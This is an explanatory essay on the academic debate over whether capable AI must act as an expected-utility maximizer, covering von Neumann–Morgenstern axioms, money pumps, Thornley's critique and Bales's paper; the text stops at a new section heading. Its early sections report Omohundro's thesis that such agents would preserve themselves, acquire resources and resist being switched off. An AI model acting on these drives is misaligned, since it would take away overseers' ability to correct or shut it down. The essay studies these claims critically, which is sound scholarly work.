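# Must advanced AI maximize expected utility? What academic philosophers have argued

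## The argument that capable AI must maximize expected utility, 2007 to 2021

The coherence argument is an informal argument that a very capable AI system will choose as if it maximizes expected utility, whatever its builders intended and whatever goes on inside it. The reason given is that a system that chose in any other way would sometimes throw away things it values. The argument spread through talks, essays and posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. People who accept it usually also conclude that a capable maximizer of almost any utility function would gather resources, protect itself and resist being switched off. Starting in 2022, academic philosophers, including Johan Gustafsson, Elliott Thornley, Adam Bales and J. Dmitri Gallow, examined the steps in this reasoning.

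### Expected utility and the four axioms

Expected utility is a score for a choice whose result is uncertain. Each possible outcome has a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it. Multiply each utility by the probability of that outcome, add up the products, and the sum is the expected utility of the act. For an act a with possible outcomes o:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Suppose an agent's utilities are 1 for an apple, 2 for an orange and 0.5 for a plum. Someone offers to trade its apple for the toss of a fair coin, which wins it an orange on heads and a plum on tails. The bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, more than the apple's 1, so an expected utility maximizer accepts. If the coin lands heads only 30% of the time, the bet's expected utility drops to 0.95 and the maximizer keeps its apple. An agent is an as-if maximizer if its choices fit such a calculation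 for some utility function, whether or not it does any arithmetic.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in 1947 how to get the numbers out of preferences alone. Their agent compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write X ≽ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y (strict preference) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. There are four axioms:

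- Completeness: for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare every pair.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third thing into both options leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. Nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

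Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u exists such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X has at least as much expected utility. With finitely many outcomes, u is simple to construct. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the axioms guarantee a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If p is 0.7, the outcome's utility is 0.7. Independence then lets one replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, so the lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because stretching the whole scale or shifting it up or down changes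 no preference.

This is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described in a certain way. It involves no trades, adversary or losses, as Thornley stressed in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that violates Independence, and it doesn't show whether the violation leaves the agent worse off.

Money pumps are the usual answer to that question. Suppose an agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a penny. The agent prefers C, so it pays. The trader next offers B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. After three trades the agent holds A again and is three pennies poorer. It has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan, refusing to trade, has a result it prefers. No utility function could fit its preferences either, since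 u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A).

The money pump depends on an agent that cares enough about each trade to pay a penny for it and accepts each offer without considering where the offers lead. A pump that also exploits an agent with foresight is harder to construct. The money pump also applies only to circular preferences, and an argument for expected utility needs a comparable argument for each of the four axioms.

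### From vulnerabilities to drives

Thornley traces the claim that agents are exploitable unless they fit an expected-utility function to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose company was working on self-improving software. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, granted that the older theory would not carry over to machines unchanged. Von Neumann and his successors had started from a list of axioms, and it is hard to argue that an AI that evolved in some complicated way will obey a particular list. He thought it a much stronger argument to show that an agent loses something by violating the axioms. He therefore replaced them with "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources (space, time, matter or usable energy) with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

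Omohundro's first case was circular preferences. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will keep driving around the bay until the fuel runs out. His other cases involved gambling, either at known odds, as in roulette, or at odds the bettor must estimate, as at a horse race. In these cases, a bookmaker may be able to offer a series of bets that the agent will accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Omohundro said that an agent free of all these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, by which he meant an expected-utility maximizer, and left the full derivation to a paper.

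Omohundro argued that an AI could correct irrationalities that evolution leaves in place. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution would remove this behavior from birds that lived among such bumpers, but it corrects only the mistakes that actually arise. A system able to inspect and rewrite its own design could look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. In a shorter talk of March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said the system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only if the drawbacks are not too great.

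The two talks also differ in how they present the link between the axioms and losses. In 2007 Omohundro correctly described it as his own reformulation. By 2008 he was wrongly presenting it as the content of "the remarkable expected utility theorem" of microeconomics. The misreading persisted even in a critical assessment of his argument, *AI prediction case study 5*, which describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a result about exploitation. The assessment instead criticizes Omohundro for supporting his argument with the human desire for self-improvement, which many humans lack.

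Omohundro derived four "drives" from expected-utility maximization that he expected in an agent with almost any goal: to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of raising its utility. For example, a chess program would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off. Writers on AI later called the general thesis instrumental convergence. Omohundro allowed exceptions for agents whose goals explicitly reward them for ignoring a drive.

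### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave the argument its most careful form in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015), an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. He began with Omohundro's round trip and priced each of its three taxi rides at $50, so that the passenger spends $150 and ends up back in Berkeley. He argued that the agent does not need to know any decision theory to correct this, because it or its programmers need only notice that the $150 bought nothing. A training process that rewards good results would push the same way. So strong and general optimization, whatever its source, should remove behaviour that is plainly worse than some easily available alternative.

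Yudkowsky argued that an advanced agent will appear coherent to observers less capable than itself, not that it will be perfectly coherent, which would take more computation than any real agent has. Suppose a lemma B helps to prove a theorem A. An agent asked about A alone may give it a lower probability than it gives moments later to A and B together, because hearing about B suggested how a proof might go. The answers conflict, since a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but a sensible reasoner with limited time could easily give them. Yudkowsky's argument is that if a human can predict a damaging inconsistency in advance, then finding it takes little computation, and a much more capable agent could have found and removed it too. Any remaining incoherence should be too subtle for people to foresee.

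That is much weaker than the slogan, and he listed ways even this claim could fail. Some inconsistencies may not harm the agent. The argument may not apply to some mind designs, and there may be an undiscovered theory of decision that is better than expected utility. Developers might also get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computing power while preventing it from modifying itself. He advised that no plan for building AI safely should depend on the AI being coherent.

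*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which Yudkowsky also wrote for Arbital, reached more readers and made larger claims. One of its examples illustrates what "as if" means. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he turns down one option at $300,000 a life while accepting another at $600,000, he could move the money and save more people. Leaving aside options too large for his budget, choices that waste no lives must fit a single price per life, even if Robert finds the idea of such a price repellent and never thinks of one. If he takes everything below $500,000 a life, refuses everything above $600,000, and is offered nothing in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

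The essay's case for Independence uses a pattern of choices named after the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), the opposite of the first. The two preferences together violate Independence because the second pair of gambles is the first pair played only if a fair coin lands heads.

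To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagined a switch set to the $1 million option. A coin toss will decide whether the subject gets the option the switch is set to or nothing. Before the toss, she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. She wins the toss. She now prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She has spent two pennies to end up with the option she started with.

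Yudkowsky took such cases as glimpses of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point to expected utility. In a footnote, he said that nothing in the essay is really such a theorem, and that its demonstrations are closer to intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. For an actual theorem, he referred readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admitted he could not reduce to a simple demonstration. Thornley later objected that none of the theorems usually cited is a coherence theorem of this kind.

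### Two claims under one name

As Thornley observed in *There are no coherence theorems*, philosophers and economists who use money pumps usually conclude that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms. Writers on AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy them. The claim about rationality concerns how agents ought to choose, while the claim about AI is a forecast, and either could be true without the other. Most people's choices in Allais's experiment violate Independence, and proving those choices irrational would not stop people from making them. Conversely, training might produce an agent that behaves exactly as if it maximized expected utility, even if rationality did not require this.

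Even if agents are required to maximize expected utility, we still need a reason to think that AI will do so. Omohundro argued that self-modification would lead AI to do it, and Yudkowsky argued that optimization pressure of any sort would. These claims concern how engineers build machines and what happens to the machines afterwards, so no result in decision theory can settle them.

### Grace's reply to the critics

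By 2018 the argument had critics on the forums where it had developed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so we can't predict anything about an agent from its coherence alone. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch it actually makes and 0 to anything else.

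Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reconstructed the argument Shah was attacking as follows. Agents that do not maximize expected utility make choices that are worse by their own standards in at least some situations. Advanced AI will tend to avoid such choices, so it will roughly maximize expected utility, which is much the same as pursuing goals. A highly capable system pursuing goals that differ from ours is dangerous. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace accepted Shah's observation about the twitching creature but denied that it refuted the argument, because coherence may make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules none out.

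Grace's main point was that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that makes it look coherent. She described an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could suppose that the program likes weekly fees whose prime factors have a large sum. But if it actually has preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for its owner's money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then it is losing money by its own standards, and there is a reason to fix it. Grace said that the agent might reform itself, the people or processes that produce it might reform it, or more coherent rivals might outcompete it.

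Grace also guessed where such corrections lead. An agent willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting a particular sequence of red and blue balls, or a ride on a dolphin. It will want much the same things as before but waste less, and so be better at getting them. If that is right, coherence pushes agents toward goal-directed behaviour, though Grace did not claim that they become fully goal-directed. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years and still fail Allais's test. Shah replied that she had answered a claim he had not meant to make.

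AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a companion page written mainly by Grace, lists what must be true before the force changes an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. An agent with no preferences of the relevant kind is not subject to the force. The page also says the force may be so weak that it is "often irrelevant". This version of the argument is the hardest to refute, but its conclusion is much weaker. Nobody in this exchange had a way to measure the force, so the argument supports only a tendency of unknown size.

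The older version of the argument is still in use. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classical "coherence theorem" and then asks why anyone should expect agents to behave that way. His first answer is the money pump, in which an agent with intransitive preferences pays for a cycle of trades and ends up poorer, so competition may over time select for agents that look like maximizers. His second answer does not depend on coherence. Developers train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into the training, although Levine notes that the trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its own goal. He thinks the whole picture has a serious drawback because it assumes unlimited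 computation, enough to update every belief exactly and to search a space of possible futures that grows exponentially. Yudkowsky had responded to the same difficulty by limiting his claim to what human observers can detect. Levine instead presents a second model alongside the maximizer, taken from theoretical neuroscience, in which an agent with limited computing power uses approximate beliefs and acts to bring about the observations its goals lead it to expect.

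## Gustafsson's money pumps and the dispute over complete preferences, 2022 to 2025

The simple money pump, which Levine still uses, works only on agents that don't look ahead. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) set out to find pumps that also work on agents with foresight, and to use them to defend all four axioms. His subject is what rationality requires of preferences, not how AI will behave. He requires that the agent know all the offers in advance, because an agent can lose to someone better informed without being irrational.

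An agent that knows the offers in advance can avoid the simple money pump. Suppose again that an agent holding A prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but that the trader charges only for the last swap. The trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A-minus for B. A-minus is a souring of A, meaning that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about (here, a small payment) and otherwise the same. The agent can use backward induction, which means working out its last choice first. It would accept the third offer because it prefers A-minus to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A-minus, and it prefers C to A-minus, so it would refuse. The first offer is then a straight swap of A for C, which the agent accepts, ending up with C without paying anything.

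### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, changed the order of the offers. In their Upfront Money Pump, the agent again starts with A. The trader offers to swap it for A-minus, then for B, then for C. Accepting any offer ends the trading, and an agent that refuses all three keeps A.

At the third offer, the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A-minus and B, so the agent takes A-minus. It has paid for A, although refusing all three offers would have left it with A for free. If small sums of money don't change its preferences, the trader can add earlier rounds until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

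Earlier pumps also worked against agents with foresight, but they relied on the awkward assumption that an agent would keep choosing rationally, and trust itself to do so, even after an irrational choice. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this assumption because the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series of offers immediately. Suppose the agent could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. It would still be rational and take C, which would make its earlier refusal of B irrational and contradict the supposition. The same reasoning then shows that it could not rationally have reached the second offer either.

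Gustafsson accepts that taking A-minus is sensible for an agent that can't trust itself to hold out for A, but he blames the agent's preferences, because they put A out of reach.

Gustafsson concludes that there are compelling money pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but only a near-pump for Continuity, in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in its chances. Each argument relies on the axioms defended before it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. Its preferences violate Transitivity without forming a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump doesn't yet apply. But suppose A is replaced with A-minus, a slightly worse version that the agent still prefers to B. Because the agent was indifferent between C and A, it should prefer C to A-minus. Its preferences then form a cycle: it prefers A-minus to B, B to C,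 and C to A-minus. If the agent had a preferential gap between C and A instead of being indifferent, it might have no preference between C and A-minus either. Gustafsson therefore has to rule out preferential gaps first, and much of his case for expected utility depends on his pump for Completeness.

The pumps also depend on an assumption that he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has already passed up. Separability allows the agent to remember everything, although a LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, asked why it makes sense to assume that agents have no memory. The central question in the dispute over Completeness is whether lost options can make a present choice rational or irrational.

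### The pump for Completeness

A preferential gap differs from indifference in that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, an extra dollar in one decides the choice. In an example from *There are no coherence theorems*, someone undecided between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may remain undecided when a dollar is added to the egg. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg with a dollar less. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of them.

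Gustafsson starts from a scheme that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The agent holds the egg and may swap it for the album, then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. It can make both swaps without going against its preferences, and it would then have paid a dollar for its own egg. But its preferences don't require either swap. If it stops at the album, the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg.

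To build a pump that forces the agent to pay, Gustafsson argues that giving up the egg was already a mistake. Making both swaps is irrational, and he holds that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice. That choice must be the swap of the egg for the album, because by the time the agent swaps the album for A-minus, the original egg is gone and, by Separability, no longer counts. He adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent will do later, so the first swap is irrational even for an agent that would have kept the album. His argument yields the rule that an agent shouldn't give up X for a later choice between X-minus and some Y that the agent doesn't prefer to X-minus.

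An agent that follows this rule is safe from Chang's scheme, but the Precaution Money Pump exploits the agent's caution. The agent receives four offers for A. Accepting one ends the trading, and refusing all four leaves the agent with A. B-minus is a souring of B, and A-double-minus is a souring of A-minus. The gap is wide enough that none of these sourings closes it. Backward induction starts from the bottom row.

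| Offer | In exchange for A | What the cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-minus | Accepts: refusing could end in A-double-minus, and in nothing it prefers to A-minus |
| 2 | A-double-minus | Could go either way: refusing leads to B, and it has a gap between the two |
| 3 | B | Accepts: refusing could end in B-minus, and in nothing it prefers to B |
| 4 | B-minus | Could go either way: refusing means keeping A, and it has a gap between the two |

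So the agent accepts A-minus at the very first offer, when it could have kept A by refusing everything.

### Thornley's answer

Thornley posted *There are no coherence theorems* in February 2023. The title refers to theorems that would link violations of the axioms to dominated strategies, and he argued that none of the usual candidates does this. The theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey are representation theorems, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about degrees of belief and doesn't involve losses. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had referred his readers to, comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability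 distribution that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences loses anything.

Gustafsson's arguments link the axioms to losses only with assumptions that one can reject. Thornley rejects the assumption that a capable agent will ignore the options it has turned down. His agent follows a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. In Chang's scheme, the agent that has given up the egg won't take the egg less a dollar, so it keeps the album. The policy also blocks the Precaution Money Pump. An agent that has refused B at offer 3 won't accept B-minus at offer 4, and one that has refused A-minus at offer 1 won't accept A-double-minus at offer 2. Because the bad endings that the cautious agent feared can no longer happen,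 it can refuse A-minus and finish with A or B.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers, and can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy now forbids B because B is worse than A. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Since both options would be worse than A, an agent with foresight would have taken A.

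Other policies do less well. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in an earlier essay that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds. This policy defeats Chang's scheme, but Thornley found a case where it fails. If the agent can swap A for B and then B for an improved A, it refuses the first swap and never gets the improvement.

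Thornley's own policy needed a repair, which a commenter suggested. Suppose an agent turns down X for a gamble Y that it prefers, and the gamble goes badly. The agent should then be glad to exchange its poor result for X-minus, but the policy forbids this because X-minus is worse than X, which the agent turned down. Thornley agreed and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option.

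The policy conflicts with Separability if rationality is supposed to require agents to follow it. Two agents might have the same preferences and the same choice between B and A-minus, but only one of them gave up A earlier, while the other never had it. The policy requires only the one that gave up A to refuse A-minus. Thornley accepts the conflict. He points out that the coherence argument relies on a different premise, that the behaviour of advanced AI won't depend on options it can no longer reach. He thinks this is easy to doubt, since an agent that considers those options can avoid losses without acting against its preferences.

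### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson had already replied to policies of this general kind in his book. Resolute choice means choosing the best overall plan at the start and keeping to it, even if deviating would seem better at a later step considered alone. An agent with circular preferences could resolve to refuse every offer in the Upfront Money Pump and so keep A. Gustafsson points out that the agent prefers C to A at the last offer. If it refuses C anyway, it acts against its own preference at the moment of choice, which he considers irrational. If it changes its preferences to stop wanting C, it has given up the preferences the pump was meant to discredit, and the argument has succeeded. The agent might instead say that it cares about keeping to its plans or about not being pumped. Gustafsson replies that a past decision is not in itself a reason to act on it now,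 and that caring about a lost chance to keep A for free is caring about a sunk cost.

These replies work against an agent with circular preferences, but not against Thornley's agent, which neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. The closest thing to this in the book is what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, which is to keep to your plan as long as you don't prefer to depart from it. He grants that his argument for Completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that it does. Suppose an agent planned to keep A in the Precaution Money Pump and has reached offer 4. It never preferred the plan of keeping A to the plan of ending with B-minus. It ruled out B-minus only because B was available and better, and B is no longer available, so taking B-minus isn't irrational.

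At most, this shows that an agent may drop its plan without being irrational, not that keeping the plan is irrational. An agent that reliably keeps its plan won't lose money. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain how it will break future ties, and argues that his rule of caution still applies because none of the assumptions behind it concerns what the agent expects. His answer is consistent, but it implies that a swap is irrational even when the agent knows that no loss will follow, which is a good reason to doubt one of the assumptions. The argument is even weaker as a forecast about AI, because a machine can keep a record of what it has refused and act on it, whether or not rationality requires this.

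Thornley's success is limited, however. He suggests that if the argument for Completeness fails, money pumps have established none of the other three axioms. That is fair for Transitivity as a whole, but Gustafsson's pump against circular preferences doesn't rely on Completeness, and Thornley's own proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Gustafsson defended Completeness again in *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, published in Theory and Decision in May 2025.

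### The replies on the forums

Much of the reaction to *There are no coherence theorems* concerned its title. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it "just straightforwardly wrong", arguing that the theorems exist and plainly bear on coherence. He said one could as well claim that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that readers may use the phrase as they like, but that no theorem establishes what the coherence argument needs, and his critics had no counterexample to that claim.

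Habryka also challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem "very dumb". Another commenter suggested a system for which complete preferences would take too much computation, one that copies the incomplete values of humans, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. The first suggestion is the least convincing, because completeness, as Gustafsson understands it, requires only that the agent could rank any two options if it compared them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

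Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised a more serious objection: an agent with gaps in its preferences and a memory looks from outside like an agent with complete preferences. If so, it might still be an as-if maximizer, which is all the coherence argument is meant to establish. Thornley replied that behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent is wasting anything. An agent that pays to go from vanilla ice cream to strawberry, to chocolate and back to vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. The coherence argument can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies what the preferences are about, and then an observer can detect gaps. In the egg example, an agent that has never been offered the egg at full value may pick either the album or the egg less a dollar. It may still pick either if the dollar is added back, yet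 it always prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. No utility function over those items fits all these preferences and choices.

Steiner's objection does hold for a single agent over a long enough life. After turning down B for A, the agent must also refuse B-minus when A is on offer, and each refusal adds another constraint. Thornley conceded that after turning down a wide enough variety of options, the agent must act as if its preferences were complete. He added that the agent might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it.

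In another comment in the thread, a reader questioned whether a real AI would know its trades in advance. The reader suggested that an AI that doesn't know them would do better to treat its gaps as indifference, which works at least as well when the trades are known. Thornley replied that complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises either. An agent with complete preferences might pass up A because it expects a choice between A-minus and an improved A, then find that the choice is between A-minus and something worse. It ends up with A-minus when it could have had A, but the fault is in its beliefs. This answers the claim that ignorance makes gaps exploitable, but leaves open whether agents with gaps do worse on average when they are uncertain.

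Wentworth and David Lorell took up that question in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which models an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members can each veto any trade. A member may block a trade that would harm it slightly and benefit another member greatly. If the members don't yet know which trades will come up, they can agree in advance to let some of these through, perhaps at random, so that each expects to do better than under a strict veto. A committee that has made all such bargains behaves like a single expected-utility maximizer. On this argument, the agent has a motive to close its gaps even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Thornley responded that an agent able to model future trades can take their probabilities into account when it chooses, without changing its preferences. He thought the argument applied instead to a far-sighted designer choosing the preferences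 of a short-sighted agent, and that human designers could decide to leave the gaps in.

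## Bales on whether AI will avoid exploitation, 2023

Completeness is only one axiom, and the case against it is only one way to attack the coherence argument. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, took on the argument as a whole. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, asked whether it lets anyone predict how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave. By AGI he means AI whose cognitive abilities are at least roughly comparable to a human's. He rebuilt the argument from three premises:

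- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, there is a money pump that leads any agent violating it to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be open to such losses.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI will act as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Exploitability and Avoidance together entail that AGI will satisfy all four axioms, and so will be an as-if maximizer. That conclusion doesn't depend on Informativeness, but would be of little use without it. Bales rejects all three premises and looks for a weaker replacement for each.

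### The missing pump for Continuity

Bales bases his case against Exploitability on the fact that Gustafsson had found only a near-pump for Continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If A is $10, B is $5 and C is death, the agent won't risk death for another $5 at any odds. This violates Continuity, which requires the agent to prefer the gamble when the chance of C is small enough.

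Let A-minus be A less a penny. The agent prefers A-minus to B, and B to every gamble between A and C. By Transitivity, it also prefers A-minus to every such gamble:

A ≻ A-minus ≻ B ≻ pA + (1 − p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1

So an agent that faces a 10% risk of C, and is otherwise sure of A, will pay a penny to remove the risk. It will pay the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, or of 0.01%, which looks foolish because the benefit shrinks toward nothing. But the agent does get something for its penny, because without the trade it might have ended up with C. The victim of a money pump pays for something it was certain to keep if it had refused to trade. An agent that violates Continuity suffers no such guaranteed loss, so Exploitability lacks support for one of the four axioms.

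Bales doubts that AGI will avoid near-pumps as well, though a defender of the argument could claim that it will. An AGI built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and it would then pay a fixed price to remove any chance of that suffering. An adversary couldn't easily exploit this, because if someone promised the system an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider that the person might be lying and that the £100 might do more good elsewhere.

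One could also drop Continuity and use a model with fewer axioms. In a simple version, the agent maximizes one expected utility and uses a second only to break ties. Bales worries that such models may rule out too little behaviour to be useful. He is more sympathetic to keeping Continuity as a simplifying assumption, even though no money pump supports it. Either way, the agent still looks much like an expected-utility maximizer, so the lack of a money pump for Continuity weakens the coherence argument only a little.

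Losing Completeness would do more harm, and Bales and Thornley disagree about whether the money pump for it works. Bales says in a note that he suspects it succeeds for his purposes, since he wants to model how AGI behaves, while Thornley asks whether AGI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. He adds that he can't do justice to the issue in the paper. His suspicion may come from his definition of a preference as a disposition to choose. Under that definition, an agent that might pick either of two options can look indifferent between them, even if it has a preferential gap. But Thornley's agent avoids losing money whether or not the gap is called indifference, because it refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. That is a fact about its behaviour, which is what Bales wants to model. Without a further argument from Bales, Thornley has the stronger position.

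### Is it worth becoming unexploitable?

The case for Avoidance starts from the effort that goes into making AI capable. Engineers improve their systems, companies keep the best ones, and AI helps to train its successors. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this work should tend to remove them. Omohundro had relied on AI rewriting itself, but Bales is unsure whether AI will do this and relies on the development process instead. He accepts that this process will probably make AGI less exploitable than it would otherwise be, but doubts that it will remove every weakness.

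Some institutions survive fierce competition even though their preferences are exploitable. Many company boards, for example, decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have transitive preferences, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because the weakness rarely does them much harm or because voting has benefits that outweigh it. The analogy to AI is loose, since a board has to share power among its members and a single AI system doesn't. Still, it shows that competition doesn't always remove circular preferences.

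Bales also questions whether greater intelligence brings greater coherence. Many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions between situations, and more detailed preferences can conflict in more ways. He offers these points as grounds for doubt, but his main argument compares benefits and drawbacks.

The benefits are smaller than they look, because a weakness does no harm unless someone can exploit it. To money-pump an AI that has circular preferences about a rare mineral, a trader must know about those preferences, want to exploit them, and have some of the mineral. Satisfying every axiom also doesn't protect an agent from fraudsters who use false information, employers who use economic power, or states that threaten force. Bales mentions two complications. Ordinary events could lead an agent through a losing series of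 choices without any adversary, though this would justify protection only against the series likely to arise. AI systems might also exploit each other more easily than humans do, particularly if one could read another's source code.

But making an AI system's preferences coherent takes effort that developers could spend on something else, such as teaching the system to understand the stock market, where it might otherwise lose money to better-informed investors. This tradeoff could disappear if developers had enough resources to do everything.

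Maximizing expected utility may also take too much computation. Just fifty yes-or-no facts about the world allow about a quadrillion possible states, too many for an agent to feasibly assign a probability and a utility to each. Behaving as if it had done the calculation would be no easier, since an agent that always gave the right answers would have solved the same problem another way. Bales doesn't think this settles the matter, because an agent can use a cruder description of the world or approximate the calculation, and expected utility theory may still describe it fairly well. But cruder descriptions leave out things that may matter, and closer approximations take more computation.

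Bales's most original point is that an AI designing its own successor can have a reason to keep its cyclic preferences. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. Say it prefers A to C. It will then pay to swap C for A, which its maker considers a worse outcome. The maker therefore has a reason to leave the cycle alone, provided that it cares about which outcomes occur and not just about which ones it brings about itself. It also has a reason to remove the cycle, because a successor that inherits it can lose money through repeated trades. So the example shows that becoming coherent has a drawback, but not that the drawback outweighs the benefit.

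Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He cannot quantify either, so this is a judgement of plausibility. It is most convincing for rare or contrived series of trades, and much less convincing for losses that an AI would face every day.

When an editor shared the paper on LessWrong, one commenter wished that it had covered a different argument for Avoidance, which is that a particular observer who can't exploit an AI may do best to model it as a maximizer, even if it has flaws. Similarly, a poor chess player may have no better way to predict a stronger opponent's next move than to assume it will be good. The commenter admitted that the argument is somewhat circular, because someone must first decide what counts as a good move. The rules of chess define this, but an observer of an AI acting in the world would have to know what the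 AI is trying to achieve.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

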